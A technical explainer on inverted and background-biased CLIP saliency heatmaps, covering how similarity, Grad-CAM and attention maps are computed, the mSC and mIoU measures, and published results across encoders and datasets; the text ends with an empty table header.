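# Background highlighting and inverted heatmaps in CLIP saliency maps

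## What is a CLIP heatmap, and how is it computed?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a neural network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. OpenAI released it in 2021, and developers have built it into systems that classify, search, segment and generate images. A CLIP heatmap is a coloured layer over the image, meant to show which regions match the text. Red usually marks a strong match and blue a weak one.

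CLIP correctly gives a high score to a photograph of a dog on a lawn paired with the text "a dog". Yet the most direct way of drawing the heatmap often produces a map that is red on the grass and blue on the dog. *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that, in both of the network designs CLIP uses for images, vectors from the background lay closer to the text than vectors from the object did. The score can be right while the map is wrong because they come from different outputs of the same network.

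### Two encoders and one score

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into a single vector. The two vectors have the same number of dimensions, so they can be compared in one space, called the joint space. The score is their cosine similarity, which is the inner product of the vectors after each is scaled to length 1. A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

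The text encoder is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), adds a marker at the start and another at the end, and computes a vector for every token. Each vector can depend only on its own token and the tokens before it. Only the vector for the end marker, or EOS token, can therefore depend on the whole text, so CLIP uses that token's final vector to represent the text. A learned matrix, called the projection, then maps this vector into the joint space.

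Many of the heatmap experiments use ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, as CLIP's image encoder. It cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 squares, each 16 by 16 pixels. The same linear map turns the pixels of each square into a vector of 768 numbers, called a patch token. The encoder puts a CLS token in front of the patch tokens, which corresponds to no place in the image and starts as the same learned vector for every image. The encoder then adds a learned position vector to each of the 197 tokens and passes them through twelve blocks that have the same structure but different weights.

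### One transformer block

Several proposed causes of the inverted map point to a particular part of the block, so it is worth writing out. Let $X$ be the matrix with one row per token. In the form that Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ClearCLIP*, give, with slightly different symbols, the block computes

$$q = \mathrm{LN}(X)W_q,\qquad k = \mathrm{LN}(X)W_k,\qquad v = \mathrm{LN}(X)W_v$$

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{qk^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

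$$X_{\text{sum}} = X + (Av)W_o$$

$$X_{\text{out}} = X_{\text{sum}} + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{LN}(X_{\text{sum}}))$$

LN is layer normalisation, which brings the numbers in each vector to a standard mean and spread. Three learned matrices then produce a query, a key and a value for every token. The block takes the inner product of each query with every key, divides by the square root of the key length $d_k$ to keep the numbers moderate, and applies the softmax function, which turns each row into positive weights that sum to 1. Row $i$ of $A$ contains the weights with which token $i$ combines the values of all 197 tokens, including its own. ViT-B/16 does this in twelve parallel "heads", each with keys of 64 numbers, and joins the results before the matrix $W_o$ mixes them.

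$W_q$ and $W_k$ are different matrices, so a token doesn't necessarily give much weight to itself or to similar tokens. Depending on what the model learned in training, a patch on the dog's back may get most of its new content from other parts of the dog or from the grass.

The "$X\,+$" in the third line is the residual connection, which adds the attention output to the token's existing vector. The feed-forward network (FFN) then makes another addition. It consists of two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them, and it processes each token separately, so attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. After twelve blocks, a patch vector is the sum of its starting vector and twenty-four additions, some of which carry content from elsewhere in the image. The vector at the dog's position therefore started as a description of a 16×16-pixel patch of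 the dog but may no longer describe that patch.

### What enters the score and what does not

After the last block the encoder normalises the CLS vector once more and projects it from 768 numbers down to the 512 of the joint space. With $P$ for the projection and $t$ for the projected text vector, the score is

$$s = \cos\big(\mathrm{LN}(x_{\text{CLS}})P,\; t\big).$$

CLIP discards the other 196 output vectors. The patches still influence the score because the CLS token takes in their values in every block. In the twelfth block, however, they influence it only through the keys and values they supply to the CLS token, so whatever that block adds to the patch vectors themselves does not affect the score.

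Some versions of CLIP use a ResNet as the image encoder, an older design built on convolutions (small filters that slide across the image). A ResNet has no CLS token. ResNet-50 ends in a 7 by 7 grid of vectors, which Radford and colleagues reduced to a single image vector by adding an attention-pooling layer. This layer averages the 49 vectors, forms a query from the average, and uses the same softmax attention as above to combine values from the grid. Unlike a transformer block, it has no residual connection or feed-forward network, so a proposed cause of inverted heatmaps that involves either one cannot apply to this layer.

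Training adjusts both encoders together. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million images with accompanying texts and processed them in batches of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs. If $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between image $i$ and text $j$ of a batch, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

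The first logarithm is large and negative when image $i$ lies closer to other texts than to its own, and the second is when text $i$ lies closer to other images than to its own. Lowering the loss therefore pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The temperature $\tau$, which training also adjusts, controls how much small differences in cosine similarity affect the loss. Every $s_{ij}$ comes from a whole-image vector and a whole-text vector, so no term compares a patch with a word.

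### From patch vectors to a map

The similarity map applies the score's formula to the vectors that the score leaves out. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2022 under the name Image-Text Similarity Map, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, made it the starting point of their analysis. For ViT-B/16 the steps are:

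1. Run the image through the encoder and keep all 196 final patch vectors $x_p$.
2. Normalise and project each one exactly as CLIP does with the CLS vector, and take its cosine with the text vector: $m_p = \cos(\mathrm{LN}(x_p)P,\, t)$.
3. Arrange the 196 numbers in their 14 by 14 grid.
4. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolating between neighbouring values.
5. Rescale, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1: $M_p = (m_p - m_{\min})/(m_{\max} - m_{\min})$.

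A colour scale then maps 0 to blue and 1 to red. The smooth contours in published heatmaps come from the interpolation, because the grid itself is coarse. ViT-B/32, which uses larger squares, gives only 7 by 7 values, and ViT-L/14 gives 16 by 16.

The change takes very little code. The same group's public implementation, xmed-lab's *CLIP Surgery*, includes a modified copy of OpenAI's image encoder that replaces the line selecting the CLS vector with one that returns all 197 vectors. The ResNet's attention pooling is changed in the same way, so it returns an output vector for every position of the 7 by 7 grid, where CLIP kept only the output for the average. The code also rescales the map before enlarging it, while the paper enlarges first. The order hardly matters, because interpolation takes weighted averages, and shifting or scaling values before averaging them gives the same result as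 doing it afterward. At most, the finished map's values stop a little short of 0 or 1.

This map's advantage is its simplicity. In 2023 Li and colleagues called it the "most fundamental and direct" cue to what CLIP responds to, since it needs no computation beyond CLIP's own. The patch vectors come out of the same block as the CLS vector and have the same length, so the projection can take them as input. OpenAI trained the projection to place CLS vectors near matching text vectors, and the map assumes that it does the same for patch vectors. This assumption is natural and may hold in part, but the architecture does not guarantee it.

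### Reading the numbers

Suppose, for example, that the 196 cosines with "a dog" run from 0.17 to 0.25, and that a typical dog patch has 0.19 and a typical grass patch 0.23. After rescaling, the dog patch is at 0.25 and the grass patch at 0.75, so a difference of 0.04 in cosine now covers half the colour scale. The map would look the same if all the differences were ten times smaller, and a map for "a cat" on the same photograph would also run from blue to red. A heatmap therefore does not show how well the image as a whole fits the text.

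However, rescaling cannot invert a map, because it shifts and stretches all values alike and so preserves their order. If the grass is redder than the dog in the finished picture, the grass vectors were closer to the text vector. The inversion comes from the vectors themselves or from the decision to compare them with the text.

The wording of the text also affects the heatmap's values. CLIP learned from captions, so researchers usually insert a class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". In their 2023 experiments, Li and colleagues used 85 templates for every class and averaged the text vectors, while Lan and colleagues describe the procedure with a single template. Either way, each class has one text vector, which is compared with every patch.

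Much of the evidence on CLIP's patches comes from work on semantic segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every point of an image. In the standard baseline, as Lan and colleagues describe it, each patch is assigned the candidate class whose text vector has the highest cosine with it. This compares the texts at each patch, while a heatmap shows how the cosine with one text varies across patches. If the dog patch above has a cosine of 0.19 with "dog" and 0.16 with "grass", and the grass patch has 0.23 with "dog" and 0.26 with "grass", segmentation labels both patches correctly, but the heatmap for "dog" is still brighter on the grass. In practice the baseline also segments badly, but a method that improves segmentation does not necessarily correct an inverted heatmap.

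Two other simple maps are common. Gradient methods such as Grad-CAM weight a layer's activations by the gradient of the score, which measures how much the score would change if the activations changed. Attention maps show the weights in $A$, typically the row that gives how much the CLS token takes from each patch. Unlike the similarity map, both start from quantities that feed into the score, so how well they work must be tested separately.

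### Inversion and noise

CLIP's similarity maps have two visible faults, which Li and colleagues separated in 2023 under the names "opposite visualization" and "noisy activations". The plainer word for the first is inversion. It concerns averages over regions. If $O$ is the set of points on the named object, according to an outline that a human annotator drew, and $B$ is the set of all other points, the map is inverted when

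$$\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{p\in O} M_p \;<\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p\in B} M_p.$$

Noisy activations are scattered bright spots in places unrelated to the text, such as a patch of empty sky or one corner of a uniform lawn. A map can be noisy without being inverted, for example if it averages 0.7 on the dog and 0.2 elsewhere but has three bright patches in the sky. A map with an even 0.7 across the lawn and an even 0.3 across the dog is inverted but not noisy.

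Noise and inversion can occur together. Enough bright spots in the background raise its average and can invert a weak map. A single extreme spot also sets the top of the scale, which lowers the other scaled values. In the invented example, adding one stray patch with a cosine of 0.33 lowers the dog from 0.25 to about 0.13 and the grass from 0.75 to about 0.38. Everything except that patch now looks blue, and a viewer may not notice that the grass still scores higher than the dog. The viewer would call the map noisy, but comparing the averages would show that it is also inverted.

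Some papers use the word "noise" more broadly. Lan and colleagues use it for muddled segmentation maps in general, including whole regions with the wrong label, and attribute it mainly to the residual connection. Their finding may apply to stray spots, inversion or both, and segmentation accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

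## How strongly do CLIP heatmaps favour the background?

In September 2022, Li and colleagues tested whether CLIP's inverted heatmaps were more than a few badly chosen examples. They used three collections of photographs in which annotators had outlined the objects, and five of OpenAI's image encoders (two ResNets and three vision transformers). For each heatmap, they compared the average value on the named object with the average on the rest of the picture. The background average was higher for every encoder on every collection.

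In a 2023 paper, the same group added a fourth collection and got the same result. The final version appeared in the journal *Pattern Recognition* in 2025. Most of the available figures on the strength of the inversion come from this paper and the group's earlier one.

### Score contrast

The group's measure is the mean score contrast, or mSC. For one image and one class name, it is the mean map value on the object minus the mean map value off it. With $O$ and $B$ for the two regions as before, $S_c$ for the images that contain class $c$, and $C$ for the set of classes,

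$$\mathrm{mSC} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{s\in S_c}\left(\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{p\in O}M_p-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p\in B}M_p\right).$$

mSC averages first over the images in each class and then over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Map values lie between 0 and 1, so mSC lies between -100% and 100%. A negative value means the maps are inverted on average.

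In a hypothetical picture of four patches, the two object patches have cosines of 0.18 and 0.20 with the text, and the two background patches have 0.24 and 0.26. Rescaling the cosines to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. The object then averages 0.125 and the background 0.875, so the mSC is -75%. A spread of only 0.08 in the raw cosines can therefore produce a score that looks like a drastic failure.

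For a single map, the contrast is the gap between the two averages divided by the map's full range, which here is -0.06 / 0.08, or -75%. An mSC of -20% therefore means that the gap is a fifth of the difference in value between the darkest and brightest points.

A stray bright spot widens that range, so noise can make the inversion look milder than it is. One extra background patch with a cosine of 0.34 would change the example's mSC from -75% to about -56%.

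The published scores average the map separately inside and outside the object. The formula printed in 2023 could also be read as taking both averages over the whole image, with points outside the relevant region counted as zero. A blank map would then score below zero whenever the object filled less than half the image, and the negative results would mean little. But when Li and colleagues reversed the ResNet-50 maps, the scores changed sign and kept exactly the same size on all four datasets, which would not happen with small objects unless each region had its own average.

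### Five encoders and four collections

The 2023 paper gives these mSC values for unmodified CLIP, in percent:

| Image encoder | ImageNet-S50 | VOC 2012 | PASCAL Context | COCO 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | -26.50 | -27.88 | -14.02 | -19.17 |
| ResNet-101 | -23.30 | -23.48 | -9.90 | -17.31 |
| ViT-B/32 | -21.86 | -24.06 | -17.68 | -21.02 |
| ViT-B/16 | -18.84 | -19.86 | -16.73 | -23.37 |
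| ViT-L/14 | -18.34 | -24.42 | -20.26 | -27.51 |

All twenty are negative, from -9.90 for ResNet-101 on PASCAL Context to -27.88 for ResNet-50 on VOC 2012. Their plain average is about -21%.

The inversion appears in all three datasets, so cluttered scenes cannot be the whole reason for it. ImageNet-S50 is the simplest, with 752 validation images, 50 classes and one label per image. VOC 2012 has 1,449 images and 20 classes, and COCO 2017 has 5,000 images and 80 classes, often with several kinds of object in one scene.

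PASCAL Context labels surfaces such as grass and sky as well as objects. When the text is "grass", a map that highlights the lawn scores above zero because the lawn is the named region. This may be why four of the five encoders come closest to zero on this collection. That pattern would be consistent with maps that highlight the lawn whatever the text, but Li and colleagues don't report separate scores for surfaces and objects.

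A larger network does not remove the problem. ViT-L/14, the largest of the three transformers, has the mildest score of all encoders in the table on ImageNet-S50 but the worst on COCO. Small differences between encoders deserve little weight, because the score depends on the range of the map. In 2022 the group noticed that encoders with a finer grid gave more detailed maps with more visible noise, and such noise pulls mSC toward zero.

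The wording of the prompt also makes little difference. Li and colleagues used the single prompt "a photo of the" followed by the class name in 2022, and averaged templates in 2023. For the fifteen combinations of encoder and dataset that appear in both papers, the results differ by no more than three points.

The ResNets' maps are inverted about as strongly as the transformers', but ResNets have no CLS token and no feed-forward network in the last block. An explanation that depends on either component can therefore cover at most three of the five encoders, and the ResNets' maps would need a separate explanation.

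### Why overlap scores miss the inversion

Researchers more often judge a map by how well it overlaps with the object's true outline. They choose a threshold and mark every point above it as object. The intersection over union (IoU) is the area this mask shares with the real object, divided by the total area the two cover together. Its mean over a collection of images is the mIoU. A perfect mask scores 100%. In these tests, a map that is bright everywhere except on the object scores well above 0, even though it should score close to 0.

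The reason is the threshold. Maps differ in their overall brightness, so a fixed threshold would favour some methods over others. To avoid this, Li and colleagues tried thresholds in steps of 0.01 on each image and kept the one whose mask fitted best. The lowest threshold marks the whole picture as object. That mask contains all of the object, and the two together cover the whole picture, so the score is

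$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{all}} = \frac{|O|}{|O|+|B|},$$

which is the object's share of the area. The search can never return less than this.

In the four-patch example, the object fills half the picture, so marking everything scores 50%. Raising the threshold just above 0 removes the darkest patch, which belongs to the object, and the score drops to 25%. Above 0.25, no object patches remain and the score is 0. The search keeps the highest score, 50%. A blank map would also score 50%, even though it lacks the information that the inverted map contains.

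CLIP's scores look very much like this floor. In the 2022 tests, the five encoders had mIoUs of 17.3–18.0% on VOC 2012, 9.7–10.6% on COCO, and 27.9–28.2% on ImageNet-S50, but their mSC values varied by eight or nine points within each dataset. The mIoUs vary so little across such different networks that they seem to mostly reflect object size. This is an inference, since the paper does not give the average object size.

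Good maps do get a higher mIoU. The modified maps that Li and colleagues proposed in 2023 reached between 51% and 56% on VOC 2012. But inverted and uninformative maps get the same low score, and only a signed measure such as mSC distinguishes them.

### Exceptions behind the averages

An mSC of -20% is a mean over a collection of maps, so individual maps can differ from it. If three-quarters of the maps had a contrast of -35% and the rest had +25%, the mean would be -20%, but a quarter of the maps would correctly favour the object. Li and colleagues report means but not the share of maps that are inverted. The appendix to their 2022 paper shows some examples with red regions on the object, so there are exceptions.

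*TraceCLIP* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP on COCO using rectangular boxes around the objects instead of exact outlines. As in the earlier results, the average response was lower inside the box than outside it. The brightest patch fell inside the box in 19.9% of cases with ViT-B/16 and in 14.0% with ViT-L/14.

These rates show that the brightest point of an unmodified CLIP map is usually outside the named object. They do not measure the share of correct maps, because a map can have its brightest patch on the dog and still be darker on the dog than on the lawn on average. A box also usually includes some background in its corners, and a patch chosen at random would land inside the box as often as the box's share of the picture.

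### Other pictures and newer encoders

Researchers working on other problems later found the same pattern. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) wanted a better way to score captions, so they compared every text token with every image patch instead of using only the EOS token. They plotted these cosine similarities for a photograph with a backpack and gloves, paired with four different sentences. They found that tokens naming an object had low similarity to the patches showing it, and connected this with earlier reports of inverted maps.

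The example extends the observation from whole prompts to single words, but it comes from a single photograph. CLIP's training never compares the final vectors of individual words with anything, so a poor match with those vectors is less surprising than a poor match with the EOS vector.

In *β-CLIP* (2025), Zohra, Zhao and colleagues drew heatmaps for short phrases and long captions. The original CLIP's maps often highlighted grass, sky or walls that had nothing to do with the phrase, and so did the maps from a version they had trained further on long captions.

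The same maps also highlighted striking parts of the object. On a photograph of a bird, the baselines highlighted the beak even when the text was "wings" or "body". Zohra and colleagues describe this as a bias toward whatever stands out visually, which is different from a preference for the background. They show pictures but report no contrast scores. Their own method takes patch vectors from a last block that skips the query-key comparison. If they made the baseline maps the same way, those maps differ slightly from the standard similarity map.

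*TeD-Loc* (2025), a paper on locating objects with only image-level labels for training, reports that the dot product between CLIP's patch vectors and a class name locates the object poorly, and takes this as confirmation that the text vector need not be correlated with the local patches. Poor localization alone doesn't show whether a heatmap is unrelated to the object or favours the background. A lack of correlation would put mSC near zero, but the values in the table are well below zero.

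All twenty values in the table are for OpenAI's original models. There seem to be no published mSC values for newer encoders, including OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and SigLIP (Google's later model). *CLIP Tricks You* (Lee and Choi, 2026) also tested an OpenAI model, ViT-L/14, but with a different measure. It ranked an image's patches by their similarity to a phrase describing one object, and that object's patches came near the bottom. Ranks do not show how large the differences in similarity are, so they cannot be compared with the mSC values. The study also does not show whether encoders trained on other data or with another loss behave the same way.

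In 2022 Li and colleagues called the phenomenon universal for CLIP, meaning that it occurred in both kinds of network. Oh and Kim (2026) use reversed similarities in *AnchorPrune* to choose which patches to pass to a language model, but they write only that CLIP's patch similarities can respond more strongly to the background. The measurements support a position between these two. OpenAI's encoders favour the background on average in every collection tested, but individual maps can favour either the background or the foreground.

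### Finding the object and explaining the score

Both mSC and mIoU measure localization by comparing a heatmap with the outline of an object. A heatmap meant to explain CLIP's score should mark the parts of the image that the score depends on, which may lie outside the object. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) shows a photograph in which CLIP recognises a water ouzel, a bird that lives along streams, from the water around it. An accurate map of that prediction would be bright on the water and dark on the bird, and its mSC would be negative. A negative mSC alone therefore does not show that a map misrepresents the model.

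Settling that question requires removing part of the image's information and measuring how the score changes. Agarwal and colleagues grouped each image's patches by vector similarity. They then prevented every token from attending to one group, in all layers, and recorded how far the cosine between the CLS vector and the text fell. A large fall means that the score depended on that group.

By this method, background regions accounted for only 9.1% of the errors that CLIP's ViT-B/16 made on ImageNet and 6.7% on CounterAnimals, a collection of animals in usual and unusual surroundings. Confusion between similar-looking classes was much more common. The same encoder has an mSC of -18.84% on ImageNet-S50, so its similarity maps favour the background much more often than its errors seem to depend on it.

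That comparison is indirect evidence of a real mismatch between map and score. The percentages cover only wrong answers, and CLIP can also use the background to reach a right one, as with the water ouzel. When Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 kinds of surroundings, accuracy fell by almost 24 points on average. It hardly changed for some classes but fell by more than 50 points for others. For the classes with these large drops, a heatmap that highlights the background may be a partly correct explanation of CLIP's answer.

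They also ran a deletion test on several kinds of heatmap. The test gradually replaces the picture with noise, starting where the map is brightest, until about half of it is gone, and tracks CLIP's accuracy. If the map highlights the parts that matter, accuracy falls quickly and the area under the accuracy curve is small. They did not test the plain similarity map, so the results do not directly settle whether that map misrepresents the score.

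The two qualities can differ widely. CLIP Surgery, the modified map from 2023, and Grad-CAM had similar areas, 0.31 and 0.34, although Li and colleagues had measured very different mSC values for them on ImageNet-S50, +36.50% and -11.05%. The opposite test starts from a blank picture and reveals the brightest points first, so a larger area is better. CLIP Surgery had a clearer lead in that test, with 0.38 against 0.27.

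## Do gradient and attention maps fail in the same way?

Gradient and attention maps start from quantities that affect CLIP's score, unlike the similarity map. If they also favoured the background, the cause would probably lie deeper in the network than the last step of drawing the map.

Gradient and attention maps behave differently. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM also favours the background, though less strongly, while attention maps slightly favour the object. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM is nearly neutral, and a related method called gScoreCAM highlights the object well without changing the model.

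### How Grad-CAM works

Grad-CAM, short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, comes from research on convolutional classifiers. It treats a layer's output as a stack of channels, each with one number at every position in the picture. If $F_{p,k}$ is the value of channel $k$ at position $p$, there are $N$ positions, and $s$ is CLIP's score, the formula that Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, give becomes

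$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial s}{\partial F_{p,k}},\qquad G_p = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k F_{p,k}\Big).$$

Averaging the gradient $\partial s/\partial F_{p,k}$ over all positions gives each channel a single weight $\alpha_k$. The map value $G_p$ is the weighted sum of the channels at position $p$, with negative sums set to zero. Changing the text changes the gradients and therefore the map.

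### No gradient at the final patch vectors

Grad-CAM cannot use the same vectors as the similarity map. The score depends on none of the final patch vectors, so

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_p} = 0\quad\text{for every patch } p.$$

This zero is exact, so all the channel weights are zero and the map is blank. Wall and colleagues saw nearly blank maps for the same reason in the last layer of an ordinary ViT-B/16 classifier, whose output also depends only on the CLS token.

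The score therefore places no direct constraint on those vectors. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) proved this for a toy transformer with one attention layer. They found a family of weight settings that all give identical class scores on every image, and therefore the same training loss. Some produce patch maps that favour the object on average, and others produce maps that favour the background.

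To get a map from a vision transformer, researchers have to apply Grad-CAM to an earlier layer. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the output of the second-to-last block, where the patch vectors still affect the score.

However, the patch vectors at that depth already favour the background. Schaffer and colleagues compared them with the text on PartImageNet++, a collection of ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. The object had a higher average similarity to the text than the background did in only 2.0% of the images for OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and 4.3% for ViT-L/14. These figures also measure how common inversion is among individual maps, which the mSC averages do not. The study did not test gradient maps.

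Grad-CAM can use any of the twelve blocks, not only the second-to-last. Within a block, it can also use the normalised input to the attention step, the attention weights, the output of each head or the feed-forward network. The channel weights can come from the patches' gradients or from the CLS token's. Wall and colleagues counted well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for a single ViT-B/16. For their example photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog and others looked almost inverted.

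That network was a classifier, and Schaffer and colleagues found that patch maps from classifiers of this type favour the object in about 98% of images. A single inverted Grad-CAM map is therefore weak evidence about CLIP. Papers also often don't report which layer they used. Of the 175 papers in Wall and colleagues' survey that used such methods on vision transformers, 101 cited only the original Grad-CAM paper or other methods for convolutional networks. Li and colleagues, whose Grad-CAM scores for CLIP appear below, don't name the layer they used on ViT-B/16 either.

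### How averaging can brighten the background

Averaging the gradients over positions discards the information about where a channel mattered. In a hypothetical picture, half the patches show a dog and half show grass, and the layer has two channels:

| | Dog patches | Grass patches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1, value | 2 | 0 | |
| Channel 1, gradient | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Channel 2, value | 1 | 4 | |
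| Channel 2, gradient | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |

The grass doesn't affect the score, because every gradient there is zero. But channel 2 gets the larger weight because of its gradient on the dog, and its values are highest on the grass. So Grad-CAM gives the dog $0.1\times2 + 0.3\times1 = 0.5$ and the grass $0.1\times0 + 0.3\times4 = 1.2$. Multiplying values and gradients patch by patch, before averaging, would have given the dog 1.0 and the grass 0.

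In a convolutional classifier that averages its last feature grid and then applies a linear layer, each channel has the same gradient at every position, so averaging the gradient over positions loses nothing. In a transformer, the gradient can vary greatly between patches. Within one attention head, the gradient that reaches a patch through its value vector is proportional to the CLS token's attention weight on that patch. If one patch has a weight of 0.3 and another 0.001, the first receives 300 times as much gradient.

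The example shows that averaging can invert a map, but not that it does so in CLIP. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues, described below, suggests that averaging is not the main problem.

### Attention from the CLS token

The simplest attention map shows the CLS token's attention weights in the last block, averaged over the heads. CLIP's image encoder does not take the text as input, so this map is the same for every prompt. If the map favours the dog in a photograph of a dog on a lawn, it is correct for "dog" and inverted for "grass".

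Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, introduced a method that brings in the text through gradients. Li and colleagues call it Bi-Modal, and other papers call it GAME or CheferCAM. For CLIP's image encoder, it computes one matrix per block,

$$\bar{A} = \operatorname{mean}_{h}\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_h}\odot A_h\right)^{+},$$

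where $A_h$ is the attention matrix of head $h$, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $+$ sets negative results to zero. An entry is large if one token attends strongly to another and if more of that attention would raise the score.

The method then combines the blocks. It starts with a relevance matrix $R$ equal to the identity, meaning that each token depends only on itself, and updates it at every block from first to last:

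$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}R.$$

The product accounts for indirect paths. If the CLS token attends to patch 5, and patch 5 took in content from patch 9 in an earlier block, patch 9 gets some of the credit. The CLS row of the final $R$ is the heatmap.

This method avoids the blank-map problem. In the last block, only the CLS token's row of attention has a gradient, because the other rows affect only the patch vectors that CLIP discards. The attention among patches in that block therefore affects a similarity map but not a Bi-Modal map.

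The attention weights still don't depend on the text. If the CLS token gives one patch 300 times the weight of another, the gradients would have to favor the second patch by more than that to make it brighter. Maps for different words on the same photograph can therefore look alike. In 2022, Li and colleagues found that Bi-Modal maps on ViT-B/16 were dotted and almost identical for different categories.

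### Comparing the scores

Li and colleagues later tested five kinds of map on OpenAI's models. pLRP, or partial layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the score backward through the network in shares and uses the shares in the last attention layer to weight its heads. gScoreCAM selects channels by their gradients, uses each one as a mask on the photograph, and weights it by the score that CLIP gives the masked picture. On VOC 2012 the results, in percent, were:

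| Map | ViT-B/16, mSC | ViT-B/16, mIoU | ResNet-50, mSC | ResNet-50, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity map | -19.86 | 17.36 | -27.88 | 17.78 |
| Grad-CAM | -14.51 | 17.90 | +1.76 | 22.93 |
| Bi-Modal | +6.76 | 30.64 | – | – |
| pLRP | +8.88 | 31.73 | – | – |
| gScoreCAM | +1.59 | 11.33 | +33.69 | 48.53 |

Bi-Modal and pLRP, in the versions they tested, do not apply to a ResNet.

On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM's mSC (the average on the object minus the average off it) is negative on all four datasets and lowest on COCO, at -18.91. The 2022 paper by the same group also found negative values for ViT-B/32, including -10.38 on VOC 2012. So on these two transformers, Grad-CAM, like the similarity map, highlights the background more than the object, at least in the group's implementation.

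On ResNet-50, the same method scores between +0.76 and +1.89 on the four datasets. A score near zero could mean that all the maps are uninformative, or that some are correct and others inverted. The mIoU suggests a mixture. On VOC 2012 it is about five points higher than a blank map would score with the same threshold search, so at least some of the maps must fit the object fairly well.

The attention-based maps have low positive scores partly because they are sparse. Suppose a dog fills 50 of the 196 patches. One of its patches has the value 1, the other 49 average 0.08, and the background averages 0.04. The dog is about twice as bright as the background, but the contrast is only 5.8%. Bi-Modal's mIoU of 30.64%, well above that of a blank map, also suggests that its maps are more useful than an mSC of +6.76 implies.

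However, a positive score does not show that these maps depend on the text. VOC 2012 tests only objects, so a map that highlights prominent objects whatever the prompt would score fairly well. Bi-Modal and pLRP have their lowest scores, +3.95 and +6.24, on PASCAL Context, which also includes surfaces such as grass and sky. Maps that depend only partly on the text would produce this pattern, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

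On ResNet-50, gScoreCAM scores +33.69, while the similarity map scores -27.88 with the same weights. gScoreCAM's score is not far below the +44.60 that Li and colleagues reached by altering how the network computes its output. Its scores on the other three datasets are also positive, from +13.32 on COCO to +33.80 on ImageNet-S50. An unmodified CLIP model can therefore yield a well-placed map, and at least on ResNet-50, the inversion depends heavily on the method used to extract the map.

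Some of gScoreCAM's accuracy comes from running the whole network again on masked images and measuring how the score changes, so its accuracy does not mean that the final patch vectors contain the object's correct location.

Its result on ViT-B/16 is harder to interpret. The mIoU of 11.33% is lower than the roughly 17% that the threshold search should return even for a blank map, so these maps were probably processed differently. For example, some may have failed and counted as zero. The mSC of +1.59 therefore deserves little weight, and it does not show that transformers lack the information that the ResNet has.

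### Sparse attention and separate heads

*Grad-ECLIP* tests more directly why attention maps explain CLIP poorly. Zhao and colleagues described the softmax weights as "extremely sparse", meaning that a few positions receive almost all the attention. Their own map combines three quantities from the last block:

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{i,c}\Big).$$

Here $v_i$ is the value vector of patch $i$, $w_c$ is the gradient of the score with respect to channel $c$ of the CLS token's attention output, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight for the patch's position. They tried three choices of $\lambda_i$ and compared the maps by eye:

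- With the softmax weights, the result was equivalent to the raw attention map, because the few large weights overwhelmed everything else.
- With the query-key products behind the softmax, rescaled evenly to run from 0 to 1, the maps covered the named object.
- With $\lambda_i = 1$ everywhere, the maps still marked the object but had more noise in the background and around its edges.

The version with $\lambda_i = 1$ also tests the averaging problem from the two-channel example, because it applies one set of channel weights to every patch and ignores where the CLS token attended. With a single attention head, it gives the same map as Grad-CAM applied to the value vectors, up to a constant factor. Yet it does far better than Grad-CAM applied to the output of the second-to-last block (see the figures below). Averaging over positions is therefore not enough to ruin a map, and the choice of features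 seems to matter more.

Zhao and colleagues made their maps by running the last attention step as one large head instead of the usual twelve. When they restored the twelve heads, the maps also highlighted some of the surroundings. On a photograph of a dog and a car, the maps from separate heads highlighted different regions, including some outside the named object. Zhao and colleagues infer that the separate heads help CLIP encode context.

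These are visual comparisons on a few pictures. The cleaner single-head map also describes a computation that OpenAI's model does not perform. If the original heads bring context into the score, a faithful map should show some of it.

For a broader test, they ran the same kind of deletion test as Agarwal and colleagues, and the opposite insertion test, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They also checked how often the brightest point lay on the object, using 12,419 outlined images. Rollout, in this table, is an older method that multiplies the attention matrices of successive blocks without using the text:

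| Map | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) | Brightest point on object |
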